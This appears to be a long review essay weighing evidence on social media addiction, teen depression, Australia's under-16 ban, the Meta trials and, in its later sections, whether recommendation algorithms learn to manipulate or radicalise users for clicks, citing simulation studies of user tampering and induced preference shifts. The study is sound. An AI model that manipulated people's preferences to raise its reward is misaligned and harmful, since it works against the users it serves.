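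Anderson and Wood measured symptoms with the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. It has six questions, one for each sign of addiction in a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a growing need for use, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse after cutting down. People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses a common cut-off of 24 points out of 30. The most common symptom in Anderson and Wood's survey was thinking about Instagram a lot, according to Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*. Only about 4% often felt restless or troubled when they couldn't use it.

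The cut-off strongly affects who counts as addicted. Someone who gives the highest answer on four symptoms and the lowest on the other two scores 22, which is below the cut-off. A reader who commented on the Techdirt article objected that Anderson and Wood also required every answer to reach the midpoint of the scale. Under that rule, a person with five severe symptoms and one mild one doesn't count as addicted, even with a score of 27. A strict rule is reasonable for a word as serious as addiction, but no one can check it against a doctor's diagnosis because there is no agreed diagnosis.

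The other main weakness is the sample, whose average age was 44, while most of the public argument is about teenagers. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers should repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30. Surveys of students produce much higher figures. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put the rate among university students at 18.4%, and a survey in Singapore that found 29.5% at risk. *The impact of social media use on college students’ mental health* cites a rate of 8.64% among medical students in Punjab.

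These rates vary too much for anyone to quote one as the share of people addicted to social media. Age and country probably explain some of the variation, and different questionnaires and cut-offs explain some of the rest. The 2% figure is good evidence that few middle-aged Americans have severe symptoms, though 2% of 100 million users would still be two million people. We can learn very little from it about fifteen-year-olds.

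Many of the 18% may also have meant something milder than clinical addiction. People say they are addicted to chocolate, and the Techdirt reader who objected to the cut-off recalled that players were calling EverQuest "Evercrack" decades ago. If an Instagram user meant only that she would like to use it less, she hasn't overestimated how addicted she is.

### Addiction or habit?

Anderson and Wood think most heavy use is habit. A habit is something a person does automatically in a familiar situation, such as reaching for the phone on the bus. It can be hard to break by willpower alone, but it doesn't require craving or withdrawal, and its remedies differ from those for addiction. Martín-María suggests turning off notifications, keeping the phone out of sight or setting the screen to grey. In the survey, half of the frequent users recognised that they had Instagram habits.

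Between November 2021 and November 2024, American news outlets published 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". Coverage peaked when people sued Meta. These counts don't show that journalists believe social media is addictive, because they would include articles that report a lawsuit or doubt that the addiction exists.

In a second study, Anderson and Wood tested whether calling Instagram use addictive does harm. They divided 824 adult users into two groups. Before answering a set of questions, one group read a warning from the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive use is addictive, and reflected on their own "addictive" use. The other group answered the same questions without this introduction. People in the first group felt less in control of their use, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed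 attempts to cut down.

The introduction took about two minutes, and Anderson and Wood think that years of news coverage probably have a larger effect. They may be right, but they measured feelings immediately afterwards and didn't track whether people then used Instagram more. Someone who has just read an official warning may also remember failures they would otherwise have overlooked, which would make their answers more accurate. The experiment is a reason to use the word "addiction" carefully, but it doesn't justify Techdirt's suggestion that talk of addiction may do more harm than the platforms.

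Economists have studied self-control without deciding who is an addict. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones. They paid some of them to cut their screen time for a few weeks, and these people still used their phones less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly habit. The researchers let others set daily limits on their own apps, and this group's use fell by about 16%. Their choice to set limits suggests a self-control problem, because someone who is happy with how much they scroll has no reason to set a limit that binds them. Using a model fitted to these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

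That figure depends on the model and on volunteers, but it is the best support for Altman's version of the claim. Writers on AI have good evidence for saying that many people use feeds more than they want to. "Addictive" also suggests craving and withdrawal, which most adult users don't seem to have. The claim that people become dependent on chatbots needs separate evidence.

### Did social media make teenagers depressed?

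The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that social media is addictive and damages mental health in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Between 2010 and 2021, the share of American teenagers who reported a major episode of depression in the past year more than doubled. Haidt blames this on smartphones and social media replacing play and time with friends in the first half of the 2010s. He argues that they deprive children of sleep and company, break up their attention and addict some of them. Jean Twenge had made a similar argument in *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), noting that teenagers' mental health started to worsen around the time most Americans came to own a smartphone.

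Haidt and Twenge also point out that the heaviest users are the unhappiest. In British data that Haidt cites, girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent none. He argues that similar declines in mental health in several other English-speaking countries make a purely American explanation less likely.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists at Cambridge and Oxford, had come to a very different conclusion from some of the same data. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the same surveys, eating potatoes regularly had nearly as strong a negative association with well-being, and wearing glasses had a stronger one.

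The two sides disagree partly about what to measure. Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% covers both boys and girls and every kind of screen, including television. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. For girls and social media alone, Haidt and Twenge put the correlation at up to about 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variation. Haidt and Twenge are right that an average across television and Instagram can hide a problem with Instagram.

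They are also right that a factor can explain a small share of the variation in an outcome and still go with a large difference in risk. Suppose that half of all girls use social media heavily, and that 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of the others. Heavy users then have twice the risk, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.14, which means that use explains 2% of the variation in who is depressed. The rest of the variation is among girls with the same level of use. A reader who sees only the doubled risk or only the 2% will get a misleading impression.

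Neither number shows what caused the depression. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made this objection in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Studies that followed young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used social media more, or differently. Odgers also listed other possible causes of the rise in depression, including violence, discrimination and the long aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

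Haidt replies that none of these other causes explains why teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries at about the same time. That is a fair challenge, but timing is weak evidence when so many other things changed in the same decade. In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* (2023), Matti Vuorre and Przybylski found no sign that well-being fell as Facebook spread, though national averages could easily hide harm to one age group.

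Orben's later work gives some support to worries about age. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), she and her colleagues followed more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21. Girls who used social media more than usual at ages 11 to 13 were somewhat less satisfied with life a year later. For boys, the pattern appeared at 14 and 15, and for both sexes again at 19. People whose life satisfaction fell also tended to use social media more later, whatever their age or sex, so the influence seems to run both ways.

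*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a review by an expert committee of the US National Academies, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. The committee did not say that social media is safe, and it recommended standards for platform design and better research.

### What happens when people stop?

Experiments give better evidence about cause. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left became less polarised, gained about an hour a day and reported slightly better well-being. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, which was part of the research with Meta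 on the 2020 election. It compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left for only one.

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's college-by-college rollout in the United States, which began in 2004, as a natural experiment. They compared students at colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health worsened where Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it typically does after a job loss.

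| Study | What changed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrived at colleges | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Adults left Facebook for 4 weeks | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Adults left Facebook for 6 weeks | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Adults left Instagram for 6 weeks | 0.04 better |

An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the larger experiment, leaving Instagram seemed to help mostly women under 25, and leaving Facebook mostly people over 35. Only the Instagram result fits Haidt's account.

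In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (2024), Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09 in favour of less use. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, and he concluded that the experiments give no good reason to think social media harms mental health. Allcott and colleagues found almost the same effect in 2018 but reported it as an improvement. The two sides disagree less about the size of the average effect than their conclusions suggest.

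Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that Ferguson mixed experiments lasting a day with experiments lasting weeks. A person who gives up a habit may feel worse at first, so very short experiments could make social media look harmless or even helpful. They also argue that the experiments test the wrong thing, because a girl who leaves Instagram while her friends stay loses touch with them, whereas if they all leave, they may see each other more. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that people stay on platforms they would prefer everyone to leave. The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave.

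This is a good argument for testing what happens when whole schools or towns give up social media together, but it doesn't make the existing results evidence of large harm. The college study also poses a problem for AI risk arguments that blame the algorithm, because Facebook had already opened to colleges when it launched its News Feed in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues think students felt worse because they compared themselves with their classmates, which didn't require a machine-learning system to optimise anything.

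The experiments are evidence that adults who leave Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks benefit slightly on average. They don't show whether the effect is larger for young teenagers, whom the researchers didn't study, or whether it adds up over years.

### What has Australia's law shown so far?

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the big platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The duty falls on companies, and children can still legally watch videos without an account (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*). Most children haven't stopped using social media, so the law may not be the collective test that Haidt wants.

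Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17 before the country's social media ban for under-16s took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Many had kept their own accounts. Between 15% and 19% of the teenagers used a fake account, and up to 29% used someone else's. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16.

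The official evaluation is much larger. It follows more than 4,000 children and a parent of each for two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as the lead academic partner. Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids* reports that the share of children with accounts had fallen by over 10 percent at the first follow-up. Half of Australian children had no age checks, according to the headline, which is an obvious reason why the fall wasn't larger. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in the children's use of AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that they moved from social media to chatbots.

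These results are evidence about enforcement, but not yet about whether children are better off without social media, because so few have gone without it. If children's mental health had improved by March, the law would be an unlikely explanation. If it had not, Haidt could fairly say that nobody had tried his proposal.

Even later results will need careful interpretation. The law covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group of Australian children living without it. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights*, the official researchers collected their first answers in November and December and their second in March and April. Australian children are about to start their summer holidays in the first period and are back at school by the second, which could affect their mood and screen time regardless of the law. The children are also growing older, and older teenagers tend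 to use social media more. Results after one and two years will at least allow comparisons between the same seasons.

### What did the Los Angeles jury decide?

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing their platforms and failing to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

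To get around Section 230, Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll rather than on what users had posted. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta began its appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

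A jury in a case like this decides whether the defendants harmed one person. Kaley's lawyers had to show that their account was more likely true than not, although punitive damages require stronger proof in California. They did not have to show that the platforms were the only cause of her troubles. The platforms' negligence only had to be a "substantial factor", which in California means one that contributed more than trivially. Meta's point about complexity is therefore a weaker defence in court than it would be in a scientific journal.

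Whether social media harms a population is a separate question from whether it harmed a particular person, and the answers can differ. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 girls would be depressed without social media, and that heavy use raises the number to 150 without helping anyone. That would be a very serious harm to public health. But if a lawyer picked one of the 150 at random as a plaintiff, the chance that she would have been well without social media would be 50 in 150, or one in three. On the statistics alone, she would lose. To win, she would need evidence about her own life, such as medical records and testimony from people who knew her.

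If social media made 10 girls in 1,000 depressed and lifted 20 others out of depression, its average effect would be good, but a jury could still be right to find for one of the 10. The verdict for Kaley is therefore compatible with everything Orben, Przybylski and Odgers have published, and also with Haidt being right.

Plaintiffs are not a random sample of users, either. People sue because something went wrong, and Kaley's case was a test case from among thousands of lawsuits. Jurors also bring their own opinions. Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that when a federal court in California chose a jury for the states' case against Meta, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children. They may have had good reasons, but they had also lived through years of headlines about addiction. A verdict therefore partly reflects the public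 debate, and people later use it to settle that same debate.

Later cases have led to settlements but added little knowledge about whether social media causes harm. The next two young people whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. A second Los Angeles trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, opened in October. Meta settled with both, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, did the same on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). TikTok and YouTube had settled with them earlier. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial is expensive and embarrassing, and outsiders usually can't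 tell which.

### What did the Senate make of it?

On 13 May 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Los Angeles verdict and one reached the day before in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children and set a penalty of $375 million. The chair, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said the verdicts "prove what so many of us have known for years", that the companies had intentionally designed their platforms to addict children. Blackburn wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Lennett (2026) published the hearing transcript in *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*.

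The Los Angeles verdict does not establish that anyone intended to addict users. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require that intent. The punitive damages suggest that the jury saw something worse than carelessness, but in California conscious disregard for people's safety is enough for punitive damages. The verdict also does not establish how many other children were harmed. Rachel Lanier, one of Kaley's lawyers, told the senators that her client was "one of millions", but no jury had considered that number.

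Two mothers also testified. Joann Bogard's son died after attempting a choking challenge that she said YouTube's algorithm had shown him unprompted. Bridgette Norring's son died after taking a fentanyl-laced pill he had bought through Snapchat. Neither death depended on addiction or depression. Dangerous videos and drug dealing are reasons for Congress to act even if Odgers is right about mental health. Senators weaken the case for acting when they treat every harm as proof of addiction.

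### What can trial documents add?

The strongest new evidence from the trials is about what the companies knew. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal records that researchers could not have obtained by asking. According to Lanier, Meta employees described Instagram as "like a drug" and themselves as "basically pushers", and Google documents compared the company's products to slot machines. She said another Meta document set out a strategy of attracting children before their teens to win them as teenagers. Meta told the public that it did not allow children under 13, but it estimated that more than four million of them were on Instagram in 2015.

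Lanier chose these passages to win a case, and a few words from an internal message can mislead without the rest of it. We also can't infer how many users crave Instagram from a worried employee's comparison with drugs. But the estimate of underage users shows what the company knew, and the strategy is evidence of what it wanted, neither of which research on teenagers' moods could have established.

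The documents may also contain evidence about harm. Lennett writes that Meta had internal data on its platforms' negative effects on teenagers' mental health. Blackburn described some of this research as showing a "negative correlation" between social media use and mental health, the kind of result Twenge and Orben have argued about for years. Like a published correlation, an internal one doesn't establish that social media causes the harm. Platforms can produce stronger evidence, since they routinely run experiments on large numbers of users. If Meta ever varied its notifications or ranking at random and measured how teenagers felt afterwards, publishing the results would do more to settle the dispute than another verdict.

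If Hinton had social media in mind when he said that profit-driven companies would not put safety first, the trial documents are better evidence for his claim than any study of depression. A court can examine a company's record even while psychologists disagree about the size of the harm.

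## Do recommendation algorithms show that AI systems learn to manipulate people?

Russell claims that recommendation algorithms learned to make people more extreme because that brought in clicks. Internal documents can show what a company's employees wanted, but his claim doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If he is right, billions of people have already used an AI system that learned to manipulate them. Even if he is wrong, social media may still illustrate a less alarming problem, that software can maximise what a company measures and give users something they don't want.

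### Russell's argument, step by step

The passage in *Human Compatible* contains an argument with four steps:

1. The algorithm maximises clicks.
2. People with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
3. An algorithm that makes its users more extreme will therefore get more clicks.
4. The algorithm learns whatever gets more clicks, so it learns to make its users more extreme.

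The claim about clicks is roughly right, although most feeds also count replies, watch time and other reactions. The claim about predictability is shakier, and Russell gives no evidence for it in the passage. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. Extreme users are worth more only if the platform has plenty of material they reliably click on.

Russell needs two further assumptions to conclude that changing users increases total clicks. The feed must be able to change people, and the clicks gained by changing them must make up for any lost in the process. The last step of the argument requires a learning process that connects what a user sees today with what the same user clicks on weeks later. A model that learns only to predict reactions to the next post is not rewarded for those later clicks.

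In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum thread Freitas-Groff started in 2021, a commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result and click on even more of it, but that isn't why the algorithm showed it to them. Freitas-Groff also preferred this explanation and couldn't work out why Russell thought it was wrong.

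Another commenter, Sam Clarke, doubted that the two explanations differ. Clarke argued that training selects whichever model scores best, so if changing users raises the score, it doesn't matter whether the model does so "intentionally". In reply, reallyeli dropped that word and asked whether training would have selected a model that showed less extreme content if such content had no effect on how predictable people were. reallyeli guessed that it would have selected the same model, because extreme content gets clicks straight away.

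The answer matters for AI risk. If the algorithm only shows people what they already click on, engineers can fix the problem by changing the metric it optimizes. If it has learned to change people, a more capable algorithm would presumably be better at it. Russell makes this point in his closing remark about a really intelligent algorithm.

### A worked example

Suppose a user with moderate views has a 30% chance of clicking on a moderate item and a 20% chance of clicking on an extreme one. Each extreme item has a 5% chance of making the user's views extreme. From then on, the user has a 50% chance of clicking on an extreme item.

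A system that maximises the next click will always show this user moderate items, because 0.30 is more than 0.20, so the user never sees an extreme item and never changes. A system that maximises clicks over a longer period may get more of them by showing extreme items, since these could turn the user into one who clicks more often.

To find out when that pays, compare always showing moderate items with always showing extreme ones. Moderate items yield 0.3 clicks each, or 0.3T over T items. With extreme items, the chance that the user is still moderate shrinks by 5% each time. The user is still moderate at item t with probability 0.95^(t−1), so the expected number of clicks on that item is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.95^(t−1). Adding these up over T items gives:

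expected clicks = 0.5T − 0.3(1 − 0.95^T)/0.05

| Items shown | Clicks, always moderate | Clicks, always extreme | Chance that extreme items have changed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.59 | 40% |
| 18 | 5.40 | 5.38 | 60% |
| 19 | 5.70 | 5.76 | 62% |
| 50 | 15.00 | 19.46 | 92% |

Always showing extreme items gives a higher expected total of clicks from the 19th item onwards. A more flexible system that could tell when a user had changed would have a reason to start showing them with as few as 12 items left. It loses 0.1 clicks by showing one extreme item, but has a 5% chance of gaining 0.2 clicks on each of the other 11, an expected gain of 0.11 clicks.

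So far the example supports Russell's claim, because a system that looks far enough ahead does better by radicalising people. But the result depends heavily on how easily people change. If each extreme item had a 0.5% chance of changing the user, always showing extreme items would not come out ahead until the 176th item. The system would also have to detect a rare effect whose benefit came much later. Freitas-Groff doubted Russell's claim for a similar reason, thinking that present algorithms could not distinguish any such gain from noise and would do better by showing people what they already like.

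If the moderate user's click rate on extreme items rises from 0.20 to 0.35 and nothing else changes, extreme items also become the better choice for getting the next click, since 0.35 is more than 0.30. Both systems then show only extreme items, and after 50 of them, 92% of each system's users are extreme. A researcher who saw only the feeds and the users could not tell the two systems apart, even with perfect evidence that the feed had radicalised every one of the extreme users.

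The system that looks ahead would also have shown the same items if they had no effect on anyone's views, so its incentive to change people makes no difference to what it does. Telling the two systems apart requires cases where changing the user means getting fewer clicks now. reallyeli proposed a test in which the algorithm must choose between an item that people are likely to click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do.

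### What happens in simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, provide useful terms for distinguishing having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's score. It is hidden if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it isn't powerful enough or because another behaviour would score higher. In the original example, the incentive to radicalise users is hidden from a system that learns only from the next click.

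Krueger and colleagues tested how well such incentives stay hidden, using a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the program half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it one point more in the next. A program that learns only from the current round should defect, and with a standard learning method it nearly always did.

The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for points later, although the researchers had not changed how each program scored its moves. Q-learning, another common method, sometimes had the same result without the outer layer. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

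This makes the last step of Russell's argument more plausible than it would seem from the code of a single feed. When a company tries several versions of its feed and keeps the one that retains the most users, it adds an outer layer by hand. Each version may optimise only for the next click, but the company selects for whatever keeps people coming back, which could include changing them. But engineers comparing a few versions search much less thoroughly than an automated process does.

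Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer layer made the recommender accurate sooner and made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers stress that they built the changes in users' interests into the simulation, so it can show only that the training method affects how large those changes are.

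The site's audience also narrowed, usually to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. If some users stop coming, a platform's remaining users can therefore be more predictable or more extreme as a group without anyone having changed their mind.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that can credit an action with rewards that arrive later. They say a system exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. This is close to the question reallyeli had asked on the forum. By this definition, the system that looks 50 items ahead exploits user tampering when the click rate on extreme items is 0.20 but not when it is 0.35, even though it radicalises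 the same number of people in both cases.

Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people more committed to their own, as some studies of social media have found. The system learned to first work out a user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse to right-wing users. Centrists did not respond in this way, and the system gave them what they liked.

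That is the behaviour Russell describes, since the system gave up clicks to change people. But Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, and it did about as well. They find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on manipulation even though a harmless strategy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that the incentive to manipulate was weak, and a weak incentive is easy to miss when real users are noisy and training data are limited. They had deliberately chosen a learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, unlike the methods companies use.

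*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that plans ahead with one that considers only the next choice. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy, and users with certain preferences made less random choices. The recommender that planned ahead scored higher for engagement (7.49, against 5.71 for the other) and shifted users' preferences much further from where they started. When the researchers rated the same recommendations by the users' original preferences, the scores fell to −0.08 for the recommender that planned ahead and 1.99 for the other.

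The recommender that looked only one step ahead pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a change in users is not evidence that a system planned to change them. The researchers also trained a planning recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their original preferences or from those they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score was 5.28, only 8% below that of the recommender that didn't plan, and it scored 6.21 when judged by users' original preferences. In this simulation, most of the manipulation could be avoided with a modest loss of engagement.

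These three papers use only simulated users, and each simulation assumes that content changes people in a way the system can exploit. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. The papers are good evidence that Russell's argument is coherent and that standard training methods can produce the behaviour, but they can't show how malleable real users are, which the argument depends on.

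### Has anyone tested a real platform?

Russell co-wrote the paper by Carroll and colleagues, which states that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". That wording reflects the evidence better than his more confident remarks to the World Economic Forum in the same year.

Platforms do use some of the techniques behind this concern. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders that use reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum thread pointed to a paper in which Facebook had used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. The paper made the commenter more worried, but they added that it didn't make clear whether a system with no ability to plan would have done just as well.

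The Global Partnership on AI, an international body, set up a project on the effects of recommendation algorithms, with Russell as a member. The project's report, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), found that studies from outside the platforms had reached very mixed results and that none of their methods properly tested cause and effect. It proposed that governments work with companies to run the kind of experiment companies already use to improve engagement, but to measure users' attitudes to harmful content. The New Zealand government invited one company to take part.

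Outside researchers have since run proper experiments, including the one in which X's algorithm moved users' opinions to the right. These experiments measure how a feed affects people, but Russell's claim is also about why it has those effects. X's algorithm could have shifted opinions even if nothing in its training rewarded the shift.

The nearest thing to a test on a live platform is *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a large randomised experiment. The platform ran a temporary campaign, intended to do social good, that changed how people used the site. The recommendation algorithm learned from the new behaviour and rearranged people's feeds, and they stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a real algorithm can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. However, the campaign caused the initial change,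 and the algorithm only responded to it. The researchers also suggest using such campaigns to discover tastes that users already have, so the users may not have acquired new ones.

An experiment on a film recommendation site raises a similar doubt. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommendations influenced what people watched largely by giving them information, which can change what someone watches without changing their tastes. The result doesn't rule out preference shifts elsewhere, because people may respond differently to political content and the site had no obvious reason to give biased information.

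Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a deployed recommender gives up clicks to change its users. A platform could run one by training two versions of its algorithm on the same data, one rewarded only for the next click and the other for clicks over several months. If the second version showed people items that lost clicks at first, and those people's tastes then moved towards something easier to serve, that would be evidence for Russell's claim. A music service could run the test with genres, which would avoid the ethical problem of trying to radicalise people.

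### Does engagement differ from what users want?

The less alarming lesson could be true even if the system doesn't plan ahead or change anyone, as long as ranking by engagement gives people something different from what they want. Researchers have tested that condition on a real platform.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

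Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one.

These results support a narrower claim than the one writers on AI usually make. Users said that ranking tweets by engagement matched what they wanted slightly better than chronological order did, and it failed mainly on politics. The tweets were also a small sample of what people see, and answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is not much like scrolling.

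A study of X helps explain why politics is different. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's feeds for the same values. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

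Replies seem to be the main reason. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein explained that people mostly liked and reposted, and that the clear conflict with their values appeared in the posts they replied to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common reactions. Someone who argues with a politician she despises therefore gets more posts like the one that annoyed her. Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with is too broad, because it is true of replies but not of engagement in general.

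The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and Epstein doesn't know why. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may argue with that content more. In Milli's earlier Twitter study, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national survey, so the average user may have been less dissatisfied with the algorithm's political tweets than the participants were.

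Epstein and colleagues observed people's feeds in September and October 2024 without changing them. They describe runaway feedback loops in which angry replies lead to more provocative posts, which prompt more angry replies. Such loops are plausible, but two months of observation can't establish that the misalignment grows over time, let alone that it grows as the algorithm improves.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the explanation after the study came out. Bier said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, and that the company had known this. In July 2026, X gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that figure, which rests on Bier's word, is roughly right, it supports the simpler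 explanation on the forum thread. Engineers found a reaction that the algorithm was misreading and changed how much it counted, whereas a system that had learned to make people angrier for long-term gain would probably have been harder to correct.

### Are stated preferences any better?

All this assumes that people's stated preferences reflect what they really want better than their clicks do. Someone who asks for documentaries and then watches football all evening may have overstated his interest in documentaries. The studies of Twitter and X show that the two measures of preference disagree, but by themselves they don't show which one is more accurate.

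The best evidence that clicks are the worse measure is how people feel afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually chose with ones based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to pick the recommendations based on their actual choices, and enjoyed them more. But after the ones based on their ideal choices, they felt they had spent their time better and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. If that is also true of large platforms, a company that maximises clicks may be working against its own long-term interest as well as its users'.

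Ranking by stated preferences has its own problems. Milli and colleagues rearranged the tweets they had collected so that each person's feed contained the ones that person said they valued most. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could search more widely for civil posts from political opponents. But a company that ranked posts by survey answers instead of clicks might still produce the echo chambers that Pariser warned about.

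*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) offers another approach, in which users set how much weight their feed gives to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. But Epstein told 404 Media that a feed matching people's values could also isolate them. Survey answers are also a proxy, and a system that optimised for them hard enough would presumably exploit their weaknesses.

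### Which lesson does the case for AI misalignment need?

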